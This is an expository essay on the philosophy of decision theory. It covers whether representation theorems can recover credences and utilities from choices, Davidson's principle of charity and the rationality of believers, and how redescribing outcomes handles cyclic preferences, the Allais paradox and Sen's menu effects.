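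The argument depends partly on the assumption that Karl's values never change, which Lewis himself thought a serious oversimplification. If values changed at random, even more interpretations would fit. But if they changed depending on his beliefs, an observer might be able to tell two interpretations apart. Elliott imagines a man who comes to care more and more about his partner's welfare, but only if he is confident that the relationship is loving. Interpretations that assign him different levels of confidence would then predict different later choices. Elliott doubts that people's values change regularly enough for this to remove the problem.

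Lewis solved this by ruling some contents ineligible. If the ordinary and the perverse interpretation fit Karl's choices equally well, the ordinary one is correct because its beliefs and desires are more reasonable for someone who has lived his life. Nobody could then have the perverse pair of credences and values, since a more reasonable pair always fits the same choices.

This excludes the perverse Karl, but it helps less with the woman and her job. Credences of 0.40 and 0.60 can both be reasonable, depending on what she has heard and what she thought beforehand. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that an interpreter would have to know her earlier beliefs and how she understood the evidence, and her preferences reveal neither. Elliott, who is sympathetic to Lewis, adds that Lewis said little about what eligibility requires and gave little argument that its requirements would narrow the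 interpretations enough. An interpreter who relies on this remedy and calls Karl's desires reasonable may also have assumed this when choosing the interpretation, rather than learned it from anything Karl did.

### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson ask whether any existing theorem could do better. Their interpreter knows every physical fact about a woman called Karla but nothing about her mind, and there is a fact about what she believes for the interpreter to find. They argue that each theorem fails in at least one of three ways:

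- **Underdetermination.** The theorem leaves several sets of credences that disagree about which of two propositions Karla thinks likelier. Jeffrey's theory has this problem.
- **Inapplicability.** The theorem makes conditions on preference so demanding that no actual agent comes close to meeting them. Savage's theory, with its constant acts, has this problem.
- **Inaccessibility.** The theorem needs information that the interpreter could not get from the physical facts.

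Inaccessibility affects two attempts to repair Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce added the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. These would settle whether the woman thinks the job is more likely than the platform, but they are part of what the interpreter wanted to discover. Bradley instead added preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". An interpreter can offer Karla a choice between chicken with white wine and beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would reveal which conditional she would rather have true.

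Hattiangadi and Stefánsson trace the three failures to one source. If people must meet the conditions to have beliefs and desires at all, the conditions must be weak enough for ordinary people to meet. Under conditions that weak, choices reveal only the products of credence and utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think a future theorem is unlikely to avoid this problem, but they don't claim to have shown that none could.

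The trilemma threatens the attempt to derive a whole mind from physical facts, but it is much less of a problem for an economist who is willing to assume that a prize is worth the same in any weather. The charge of inapplicability needs some care even against Lewis, who defined beliefs and desires by the roles they play in typical agents. Elliott argues that the theory of those roles need only be close to the truth. This is a good answer where people's preferences are roughly transitive, but it does not help with constant acts, because nobody has even a rough preference about being dead and also being alive and paid.

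### What the theorems take as given

Elliott argues that Lewis's interpreter cannot even apply a representation theorem, because the theorem starts from a ranking of options and no amount of the interpreter's information would yield one. To get a ranking from choices, an observer has to know what the agent would do if she had only tea and coffee to choose from, only coffee and water, and so on. Lewis's interpreter instead knows what Karl does and what he would have done if he had perceived something else.

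Suppose Karl ranks a hundred things he could do this evening, with going to an Italian restaurant first, dancing like a chicken 83rd and singing a power ballad 84th. He goes to the restaurant, which reveals only his first choice. To learn how he ranks the dance and the song, we would need to know which he would choose if they were his only options. If he did not realise that his other options were gone, their loss could not explain any change in his choice. If he did realise it, he would have to revise much of what he believes about how the world works, so his choice would be evidence about a man with very different beliefs.

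Elliott accepts that the inference is reasonable when the restriction is minor. Davidson's students had to take one of two small gambles, which would not have upset their other beliefs. The argument is therefore much stronger against recovering all of Karl's credences and utilities than against measuring a few utilities in a laboratory.

Experimenters face another difficulty because the theorems assume that choices have already been described in terms of their outcomes. Bradley objects that we can watch someone choose without seeing which of Savage's assignments of outcomes to states she is choosing between. The neighbour records that the woman has chosen to be dry if it rains and burdened if it does not. If she thinks the umbrella leaks, or is taking it back to a friend, she has chosen something else. *Language-based Decisions* (2021) raises the same objection to models that describe actions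 only in terms of states and outcomes that the agent may not have in mind.

Experimenters usually avoid this by telling people what each option pays. Bradley asks why anyone who can talk to the subjects should not just ask them what they prefer. This is a fair challenge to the claim that the evidence is purely behavioural, but choice experiments can still be useful, because a student can understand "win 6 cents" without being able to say how much utility it has for him. Bradley notes that Ramsey and Savage distrusted people's reports of numerical degrees of belief and desire, not introspection in general. A radical interpreter, however, cannot describe the options in words that Karla understands until he has interpreted her.

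### Representing a credence and having one

Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that even if we overcame these difficulties and exactly one set of probabilities fitted an agent's preferences, this would not show that she had those credences. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller even though it isn't one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes acquiring Moriarty's credences and utilities while keeping his own preferences. A theorem based only on preferences would still assign Holmes his old credences and utilities, which would now be wrong.

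The problem is worse because, as Zynda pointed out, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, we replace each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. A probability of 0.2 becomes −0.75, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.75 becomes 2. This keeps the order the same, so someone who always stakes a prize on the event with the higher number makes the same bets. But some of the new numbers are negative, and they do not add up as probabilities must.

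Zynda concludes that the only real features are those that every fitting representation shares, which leaves just how an agent ranks things by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we also need facts about how much more likely she thinks one thing is than another, for instance to explain why she decides at once in some cases and hesitates in others. Under Jeffrey's theory, Zynda's policy would leave even less, because the fitting representations differ on whether the woman thinks the job or the platform is more likely.

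We therefore also have to assume that the numbers that fit an agent's preferences describe her actual credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption fails both as an empirical claim and as a definition. As an empirical claim about actual people, it conflicts with the evidence, since people reliably violate the axioms. If we restrict it to agents who satisfy the axioms, we have no evidence about their minds, because we have never met one. As a definition, it would imply that most people have no credences. It would also imply that nobody who did have credences could fail to maximise expected utility, which is the problem Buchak described for Lewis.

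The best reply comes from Lewis, who regarded decision theory as the core of our common-sense theory of persons. On this view, having a credence in rain is nothing more than being in a state that plays the role the theory describes, so there is no further fact that the representation could leave out. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson grant that a theorem could justify attributing credences if this view is correct. Lewis's view differs from what Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls constructivism, on which preferences are fundamental and probabilities only represent patterns in them. Constructivists also see no difference between being representable as having a credence and having one, but they cannot say that the woman took her umbrella because she thought it would rain. Lewis can, because he treats her credence as a real state that helps to cause her choice.

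Lewis's view handles the bank machine well, since the machine does what a teller does with cards and cash but little else that a person does. Holmes is a harder case, because if his new beliefs are really Moriarty's, then by hypothesis something other than his preferences must make them so. The natural candidates are the other effects of belief. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, mention its links with fear, anger, perception and memory. A defender of Lewis can include these links in the role that defines a credence, but then choices are only part of the evidence for it. The two women with umbrellas would make all the same choices, but a wet morning should surprise the one whose credence in rain is 0.05 much more than the one whose credence is 0.5.

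## Davidson's argument that having beliefs requires being rational

A radical interpreter could not tell the two women apart just by asking each of them how likely she thinks rain is, because the interpreter does not yet know what their words mean. Davidson thought that an interpreter could work out a speaker's meanings, beliefs and desires together by assuming that the speaker was largely rational. He also thought that a creature that was not largely rational would have no beliefs or desires.

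### The circle of belief and meaning

Suppose a man says "pelu" whenever it rains. The word may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is shining and he is always wrong about the weather. The sentences he accepts depend on both what they mean and what he believes, so an interpreter seems to need his beliefs to find the meanings and the meanings to find his beliefs. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, explain that Davidson escapes this circle by holding one factor steady while studying the other. The interpreter holds belief steady by following the principle of charity, the rule that she should interpret the speaker as having largely consistent and largely true beliefs.

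The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the two parts of this principle coherence and correspondence. Coherence concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together. Suppose he accepts "A ka B" only when he accepts both A and B. If the interpreter translated "ka" as "or", she would often find him accepting that it was raining but refusing to accept that it was raining or snowing. Translating it as "and" removes the inconsistency. Correspondence concerns how his beliefs fit the world, and it is why she takes "pelu" to be about rain. Davidson wanted her to assume agreement mainly about what both of them can plainly observe, and much less about what is hidden or inferred.

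Davidson bases the principle of charity on what it takes to have a thought about something, and kindness has little to do with it. His example is someone who thinks that a piece of ice is melting. If this person had no true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and connected with water, nothing would make the thought a thought about ice. An interpreter who finds a speaker wrong about nearly everything therefore loses her grounds for saying what he is wrong about.

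### From preferred sentences to meanings

In his 1980 essay "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action", Davidson added desire to what an interpreter must work out, alongside belief and meaning. Her evidence is now which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true. She can know that he would rather have "pelu" true than "moza" without knowing what either means. His preference depends on what the sentences mean to him, how likely he thinks various states of the world are, and how much he wants them. She has to separate these three influences.

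She starts by looking for a logical connective, using a consequence of Jeffrey's theory. The utilities of a sentence *s* and its negation, weighted by their credences, must average out at the tautology's utility of 0:

*P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*) + *P*(not-*s*) × *U*(not-*s*) = 0.

For the woman who has applied for a job, 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (−0.67) equals 0, apart from rounding. Credences are never negative, so a sentence and its negation cannot both rank above a tautology or both below it.

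Davidson applies this to the connective "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke and write as |. We can define "not", "and", "or" and all similar connectives in terms of it. For example, "not *s*" is *s* | *s*. So *x* | (*x* | *x*) means that *x* and not-*x* are not both true, which is a tautology whatever *x* is.

Suppose the interpreter suspects that an expression | that the speaker uses to join sentences means "not both". She picks any sentence *x* formed with it and checks that, for every *s*, *s* and *s* | *s* never both rank above *x* | (*x* | *x*) or both below it. She also checks that the utility of *s* | *s* is not the same for every *s*. If the expression meant "and" or "or", *s* | *s* would be equivalent to *s*, and *x* | (*x* | *x*) to *x*, so the pattern would break if he preferred some *s* to some *x*. If it meant "neither ... nor", *x* | (*x* | *x*) would be a contradiction,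 which Jeffrey's theory does not rank. Davidson concludes that only "not both" fits the pattern.

Once she can recognise negation, she can recover credences. Rearranging the equation gives

*P*(*s*) = −*U*(not-*s*) / (*U*(*s*) − *U*(not-*s*)),

which for the job is 0.67 / 1.67, or 0.40. However, the interpreter starts with only a ranking and has no utilities to put into this formula, so Davidson uses comparisons. Suppose an applicant would welcome a job in Leeds and a job in York equally, and would be pleased to hear of either, but would find it worse news to miss out on York. She must then think York more likely, since the more she expects a job, the more she loses on hearing that she has not got it. Given enough sentences to compare, the interpreter can construct a scale of credence and then one of utility. Jeffrey's theory still allows the rescaling that turned 0.40 into 0.60, and Davidson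 accepted this as the same sort of indeterminacy that we should expect in translation.

The interpreter works out meanings last. She can find the sign for identity, because someone who accepts "*a* = *b*" and "*a* is F" will also accept "*b* is F". She then watches what changes the speaker's credences. If his credence in a sentence is high when the coffee is ready and low when it isn't, she tentatively takes the sentence to mean that the coffee is ready. For words further from observation, she relies on what he counts as evidence. Davidson considers a learner who calls a bull a cow, either because she is wrong about the animal or because she uses "cow" for both sexes. If noticing that it has no udder lowers the learner's credence in "That's a cow", she was probably wrong about the animal; otherwise, her word probably covers bulls.

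The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that neither linguists nor children learn languages in this way. Davidson agreed, but said he wanted to know what makes thought and speech intelligible to others at all. This reply is fair, but it leaves a gap between the theory and actual speakers. The interpreter identifies "not both" by a pattern that must hold for all the speaker's sentences, so a single lapse by the speaker would leave the interpreter with no connective that fits. Davidson acknowledged that the theory is true only of perfect logicians, and that applying it to people requires "large doses of what has been called charity". The theory therefore shows how one could interpret an ideally rational speaker, but not that every believer is even roughly like one.

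### Why incoherence counts against an attribution

Davidson's argument for that further claim has three steps:

1. A state is a particular belief or desire because of its place in a pattern, made up of its relations to the creature's other attitudes and to the things that cause it.
2. The relations that make up this pattern are largely those of rational coherence.
3. Evidence that a creature's attitudes do not cohere is therefore also evidence that we have attributed the wrong attitudes to it, or that it has none.

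If this argument works, we can know a priori that believers are largely rational. Davidson's example is the belief that it is about to rain. If a mental state had no tendency to make someone who wanted to stay dry carry an umbrella, it would have much less claim to be that belief. We should also doubt that someone believes it is about to rain if she believes that whenever it rains it pours, but doesn't believe that it is about to pour.

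Davidson compares attributing attitudes to measuring length. We can represent lengths by numbers only if "longer than" is transitive. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would first suspect the way we had compared them, perhaps because one had expanded in the sun. He considers the case of preference similar, though less extreme, and doubts that we can clearly say what would convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* all at the same time.

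In "Incoherence and Irrationality" (1985), Davidson imagines a tenant choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium-sized one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium and the medium to the small, because the extra cost is modest each time. But he prefers the small house to the large, because $400 more is too much. When Davidson objects that this breaks the rules of decision theory, the tenant answers that those are Davidson's rules. He says he would take the large house if all three were available, and that he prefers the small one to it only when the medium one is not on offer. Davidson decides that he should not have asked the tenant to accept the rules, because everyone already subscribes to them, so anyone who breaks them is breaking his own rules.

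The comparison with length does not establish this much. Suppose football team A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No single scale of strength predicts all three results, but each match still had a winner. Similarly, if the tenant's choices run in a circle, no utility scale fits them, but he may still prefer any of the three houses to sleeping in the street. We have to discover whether an operation such as laying rods side by side gives transitive results, and we may find that it does for some objects but not for others.

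The claim about cyclic preferences also depends on the phrase "at one time". Choices take time, so the tenant may change his mind between the first and the third. An experimenter could reduce this problem by asking him to mark his choice from each pair on a single form. He would know that she would pick one pair at random and hold him to his answer. If his choices formed a cycle on form after form, slips and changes of mind would be poor explanations. Davidson could still say that the tenant cared about which other houses were on offer, but he would need some evidence of that besides the cycle.

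### How much coherence, and whose

Fodor rejected the idea that a belief depends on its place in a large pattern of other beliefs. If causal ties to the world give a belief its content, a creature could keep the belief whatever else it thought. Davidson objected to a causal theory of this kind. He argued that a lion causes the belief that a lion is present, but so do the light coming from the lion and the stimulation of the eye, and the chain of causes does not determine which of these the belief is about. This is a good reason to think that causes alone do not fix the content, but it does not show that the missing element is rational coherence, which would take a further argument.

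The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that we can require only modest coherence of someone who has beliefs. On his view, a person with a given set of beliefs and desires must make some of the appropriate inferences and perform some of the appropriate actions, but not necessarily all. Perfect consistency is impossible for any finite creature. A truth table for checking the consistency of 138 logically independent beliefs would have 2^138 lines. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need more than twenty billion years.

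Cherniak also describes a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and doesn't want to die, but lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The example shows that incoherence is not always strong evidence against attributing a belief. The man may have kept matches away from petrol on many other days, and will say why if we ask him. This evidence easily outweighs one lapse, so we conclude that he knew about flames and petrol but failed to put two beliefs together. Davidson can accept this, since he requires only a background of coherence, but it limits what his argument can show about any particular failure.

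A different objection concerns whether interpreters look for rationality at all. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed replacing charity with a principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute to someone a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world that is as similar to the interpreter's own as possible. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only person who really has a martini is a philosopher who is in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who simply wanted Paul's beliefs to be true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter would attribute to Paul an understandable mistake about the man he can see.

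Davidson's mature view can accommodate this case, because he too asks for agreement where we should most expect it. But Grandy's principle of humanity also implies that if people like us regularly make a certain error in reasoning, an interpreter should expect others to make it too. This is harder for Davidson to accept. On this view, others are intelligible because they are similar to us, including in the ways we are irrational.

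The philosopher Stephen Stich developed this objection in the 1980s. He imagines a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass who takes a quarter, thinks for a moment, and hands back 11 cents. We understand what the boy did, even though his beliefs about prices and subtraction do not support it, because we have made similar mistakes. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich added that little would follow even if Davidson were right about the word "belief". A creature too incoherent to have beliefs might still have states that took in information and guided its actions, and we could ask how well those states worked.

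Stich's second point makes Davidson's conclusion less reassuring. It does not refute him, because he was analysing belief and desire. But if only coherent states count as beliefs, then even though all believers are largely coherent, we still have to look at how each creature behaves to find out how many are believers.

### Whether experiments can show that people are irrational

By the 1970s, psychologists had reported many errors in people's judgements of probability. In "Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?" (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that such experiments could reveal a fault in people's basic competence to reason. His argument does not depend on Davidson's. He held that the correct rules of reasoning are those that best systematise ordinary people's considered intuitions, and that an account of people's competence must rest on the same intuitions.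 He concluded that people's competence cannot conflict with the rules, and that any apparent error must be due either to something like inattention, an illusion or a lack of education, or to the psychologist applying the wrong rule.

One of his examples was a problem about a road accident. Of the cabs in a town, 85% belong to one company and 15% to another. A witness who identifies cabs correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in the accident belonged to the smaller company. Many people put the probability that the witness is right at 80%. Bayes's rule, applied to the town's cabs as a whole, gives

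(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41.

Cohen thought the people were right and the psychologists wrong, because the proportion of cabs in the town is weak evidence about the causes of this particular accident.

Kahneman complained that on this approach the subjects' errors were always excusable and the psychologists' never were. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already attacked the link between intuition and correct reasoning in 1980. Some people think a run of heads makes tails more likely, and may still think so after careful reflection. If accepting a rule on reflection made it correct, this rule would be correct for them.

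Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study of the "conjunction fallacy" is harder for Cohen to dismiss, because the rule is so simple. They described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A charitable interpreter might say they took "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half of a new group still made the error. More than half also made it when asked which description they would bet on to win $10. When another group saw an argument for each answer, about two thirds preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist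 bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

The change of wording shows how to test a charitable reading. If the students had erred because they misunderstood "bank teller", the clearer wording should have removed the error, but it only reduced it. Cohen could still call the remaining errors an illusion. But if he says this about every error that persists after rewording, reflection and the chance to earn money, his distinction between competence and performance no longer rules anything out.

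The Linda results are much less of a problem for Davidson. To say that the students misjudged the probabilities, we have to assume that they know what banks and feminists are and can follow a description, which requires many coherent beliefs. His argument implies that we could not find errors like this everywhere, but it doesn't support Cohen's claim that we cannot find any.

### Davidson's divided mind

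Davidson thought that people were often irrational, and he used the term only for conflicts within one person's attitudes. At Princeton, he once mistook the house next door for his own, walked in and sat down. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being kind, and when he noticed new furniture, he supposed that his own wife had bought it. Each belief made sense given the others, so none was irrational on its own. His failure was to keep inventing strange explanations long after his own standards should have made him consider another hypothesis.

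Deliberately acting against one's judgement is harder to explain. Davidson adapts a case from Freud in which a man throws a branch off a park path into a hedge. On the tram home, he worries that it may stick out and hurt someone. He judges that, everything considered, going back is not worth the trouble, but he goes back anyway. His wish to move the branch is a reason to move it. The wish also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best, though it is not a reason against that principle. In Davidson's account, irrationality of this kind involves a mental cause that is not a reason for what it causes.

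One person's mental state often causes another's without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower so that you will enter my garden, my desire causes your wish to see the flower in this way. Davidson suggests that something similar happens within one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the mind on this account as "weakly 'partitioned'", with attitudes in different territories that need not come into direct conflict. Someone can then believe both a proposition and its negation because he never brings the two together. But Davidson denied that anyone could knowingly believe a plain contradiction.

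Dividing the mind allows for local irrationality against a coherent background, but it could also make the theory too easy to defend. An interpreter could put any two conflicting attitudes in separate compartments and call each compartment rational. Davidson recognised the general difficulty when he wrote that if we explain irrationality too well, "we turn it into a concealed form of rationality". He partly guards against this by requiring each part of the mind to be more coherent than the whole and to contain a supporting structure of beliefs and desires. In the tenant's case, a compartment for each pair of houses would explain nothing, but separating his worries about money from his desire for space might help explain his choices if it also predicted how he chooses cars.

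In "Could There Be a Science of Rationality?" (1995), Davidson argued that his unified theory has a precise formal structure, as theories in physics do. It depends on a whole pattern of attitudes, but he did not count this as an objection because all measurement depends on a pattern. The theory differs from physics in how we apply it. An interpreter has to decide what makes sense by her own standards of rationality, and she cannot check those standards against anyone else's without using them again. Davidson neither knew nor much cared whether such a theory counted as a science. His worry applies mainly to interpreting a whole mind, since two experimenters with very different ideas of good reasoning can still agree on whether the choices the tenant marked on a form make a cycle.

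### Lewis's typical agents and Dennett's predictions

Lewis also thought that being rational was part of having beliefs and desires, but for him the requirement came from the roles that define them in everyday psychology. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), in everyday psychology we expect people to act fairly sensibly on their attitudes and to respond fairly sensibly to what they perceive. Lewis called this "near-enough rationality" and distinguished it from the ideal of Bayesian decision theory, which would require enormous amounts of memory and calculation. As Elliott presents it, the requirement holds for most agents most of the time.

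This allows for an individual who is quite irrational. Lewis illustrated this in 1980 with a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. The madman is still in pain because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in most members of his kind. By the same reasoning, the tenant could have preferences even if his choices were chaotic, as long as his inner states were of the kind that guide choice in most people. Davidson can't say this, because he identifies each person's attitudes by that person's own pattern. But Lewis's approach requires the interpreter to know which population the agent belongs to and what goes on inside its members, and the interpreter can't learn either from choices alone.

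From 1971 onwards, the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a view of belief centred on prediction. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. His early example was a chess computer, because one can often predict its next move by working out the best one. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs, which includes many animals. Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs. An octopus can learn to respond differently to the letters V and W, but Davidson thought it had no concept of either letter unless it could grasp that it might be wrong.

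Dennett replied to Stich that there may be no precise fact about what the lemonade seller believed when he gave the wrong change. This seems right for some errors, but for others we can find out what he believed. If the boy gives 11 cents every time, he probably got the subtraction wrong, while if he gives 13 cents for the rest of the afternoon, he probably miscounted the coins. We can predict his behaviour better by supposing he makes a particular kind of mistake than by supposing he is rational.

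### A threshold or particular axioms

Some of Davidson's statements support a general threshold of coherence, and others support a requirement to satisfy particular axioms. In discussing the tenant, he wrote that everyone subscribes to the principles of decision theory. But in the same essay he warned that there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality, and that different kinds of "battiness" can be comprehensible given different backgrounds. He added that the more basic a norm is, the less of an empirical question it is whether someone conforms to it. His argument supports this graded view better than it supports a list, because principles differ in how much of the pattern depends on them.

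Some rules of logic are almost indispensable for interpreting someone. If the man who says "pelu" regularly accepted sentences joined by "ka" but rejected their parts, we would have no reason to translate "ka" as "and". Transitivity is less necessary. If someone's preferences were circular wherever we looked, we would have little basis for saying what he wanted. But if only his preferences among three houses were circular, his many other preferences would still show that he wants somewhere to live and would rather not overpay for it. Independence is even less necessary. Many people violate it in Allais's choices, and we can still tell that they want more money and that they understand what a lottery ticket is.

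The argument therefore supports a threshold of overall coherence, but we cannot state it as a percentage. Davidson held that each belief presupposes endlessly many others, and it is unclear what it would mean for a certain share of them to be coherent. Dennett's approach offers a more practical test of whether the attitudes we attribute to someone predict choices that we did not use in attributing them. The attitudes we attribute to the tenant could pass this test for housing in general even if his preferences among these three houses violate transitivity, and an experimenter could discover both from his choices.

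## Explaining away a violation by redescribing the options

The philosopher John Broome invented a man called Maurice whose preferences, like those of Davidson's tenant, run in a circle. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. He explains that it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering to stay at home, but turning it down for Rome only makes him look cultured.

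### How an extra outcome removes the cycle

Writing > for "is preferred to", Maurice's choices are

home > Rome > mountaineering > home.

No utilities fit these choices, because home would need a higher utility than itself. But Maurice's explanation suggests that staying at home is a different outcome in the two cases, since only one of them involves being a coward. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the result of separating them:

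home after refusing Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home after refusing mountaineering.

The four outcomes now form a line, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit all three choices.

Redescribing the options also works for someone who has no explanation for his choices. Suppose he chooses between three options in pairs, and we describe each option by what he could have had instead. There are then six outcomes, and each occurs in only one choice. We can give a utility of 1 to every outcome he takes and 0 to every outcome he refuses, and these utilities will fit whatever he chooses.

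Five options form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 ways to choose one option from each pair. Only 120 of these satisfy transitivity, one for each ranking of the options. Transitivity therefore excludes 904 patterns of choice under the original descriptions but none under the finer ones.

If Maurice's preferences among the more finely described options are transitive, he must also rank staying home after refusing Rome above mountaineering. But nobody could offer him this choice, because if he stays home when he could have gone mountaineering, he has refused mountaineering, not Rome. Broome concluded that if options can be redescribed without limit, transitivity does not constrain "practical" preferences, those between options that a person could actually choose between.

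### The Allais choices

Allais's own version of the problem used far larger sums than the $2,400 and $2,500 described earlier. We can assign the prizes, in millions of francs, to a hundred numbered balls, from which someone will draw one.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The first choice is between A, which pays 100 million for certain, and B, a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, an 11% chance of 100 million, and D, a 10% chance of 500 million. Allais thought it reasonable to choose A and D. Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that Allais was arguing about how a rational man would choose, although later researchers mostly used his problem to test how people do choose.

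Let *u*(0) be 0. Anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

*u*(100) > 0.10 × *u*(500) + 0.89 × *u*(100), and so 0.11 × *u*(100) > 0.10 × *u*(500).

But if she prefers D to C, then 0.10 × *u*(500) > 0.11 × *u*(100), which is the opposite. No utilities for the sums of money fit both choices.

The combination of A and D is common, at least when the prizes are hypothetical. In *Anticipated regret and self-esteem in the Allais paradox*, Petit, Tcherkassof and Gassmann (2011) gave 937 French students the problem with prizes of 1 million and 5 million euros. About 45% chose A and D, while only 7% chose B and C, the other combination that violates expected utility. If the violations were slips, equally likely on either question, the two combinations should have been about equally common.

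The usual redescription includes regret in the outcome. Someone who takes B and draws ball 11 gets nothing when she could have had 100 million for certain, and she will blame herself. If she takes D and gets nothing, she would probably have got nothing from C either. "Nothing with regret" and "nothing without regret" are then different outcomes and can have different utilities.

Suppose winning 100 million has a utility of 1, winning 500 million has 1.2, winning nothing has 0, and winning nothing and regretting it has −2. The expected utility of B is 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × (−2) + 0.89 × 1 = 0.99, which is less than the 1 she gets from A. The expected utility of D is 0.12, which is more than the 0.11 she gets from C. Choosing A and D therefore maximises her expected utility. Without the regret, B would have an expected utility of 1.01, which is more than A's. But with these utilities for money,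 A is better than B only if regret lowers her utility by more than winning 100 million raises it.

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this redescription is incomplete. If she regrets missing 100 million, she should also regret missing 500 million when she takes A or C and one of the first ten balls comes up. When we add regret wherever the other option would have paid more on the same ball, A brings the same regrets as C, and B the same as D. Balls 12 to 100 bring no regret in either choice, since both options pay the same. Regret of this kind therefore gives her no reason to choose A in the first case and D in the second. It could if each option depended on a separate draw, as in the regret theory that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982.

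Disappointment works better, because it compares what she gets with what the same option might have paid. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing from B than from D. Baccelli and Mongin combine this with a cautious rule that looks only at each option's worst result. They say that the rule recommends A and D, but it recommends C over D, because getting nothing falls 11 million short of C's average and 50 million short of D's. If we instead weight the results by their probabilities, some utilities and penalties for disappointment do produce Allais's choices.

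Baccelli and Mongin argue that disappointment theory still fails to save Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Under this principle, if two options pay the same on some balls, changing that shared payment should not affect the preference between them. But changing the payment on balls 12 to 100 from 100 million to nothing changes how disappointing ball 11 would be, so it can reverse the preference. This objection depends on treating outcomes as sums of money. If the disappointment is part of the outcome, A and B no longer have the same outcome on balls 12 to 100, and the principle doesn't apply.

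Schwarz prefers to keep the rule of maximising expected utility and put limits on the utility function. He allows that modelling regret this way may be impractical, as Mongin and Baccelli (2020) claimed in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. The disagreement is partly about whether psychological effects such as regret belong in the outcomes or in the rule for choosing. In either case, a theory of disappointment can predict a choice only if it specifies how much disappointment to expect.

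### When the menu changes the options

The economist Amartya Sen described choices that seem to violate a more basic condition than transitivity. The condition is that someone who chooses *y* from *x*, *y* and *z* should still choose *y* when only *x* and *y* are available. If she chooses *x* instead, no ranking of the three options, transitive or not, could explain both choices.

In one of Sen's examples, a guest chooses first from a plate of cake. She takes the medium piece when the plate has a small, a medium and a large piece, but the small piece when it has only the small and medium ones. To be polite, she leaves the largest piece for someone else. The medium piece therefore means something different on the two plates, and we could describe it as "the second-largest piece" on the first and "the largest piece" on the second.

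In another example, an acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. When he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. Her values need not have changed, because the offer of cocaine tells her something about him. The economist Walter Bossert formalised this by assuming that, when she is offered only tea, she doesn't know whether there is cocaine at his home. She may prefer staying at home to having tea where there is cocaine, but like tea where there is none best of all, and so still accept the invitation when she doesn't know which it is.

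These redescriptions are much more convincing than the one that attaches a different label to every choice. We can say what the woman has learned. The guest follows a rule that we can use to predict which piece she would take from a plate of five.

### Limits on redescription

Broome proposed that we count two outcomes as different only when some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other. Alternatively, we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but require a rational person to be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them could justify a preference. Under either version, a person can defend circular choices only by pointing to a difference that could justify a preference, so Maurice's defence succeeds only if it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward.

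With Broome's rule, transitivity again rules out some preferences, but we can apply the rule only if we can judge which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists cannot accept it because they follow the philosopher David Hume in thinking that reason never condemns a single preference and only requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another. Broome took this as an argument against their view, since without some such rule their consistency requirement excludes no practical preferences.

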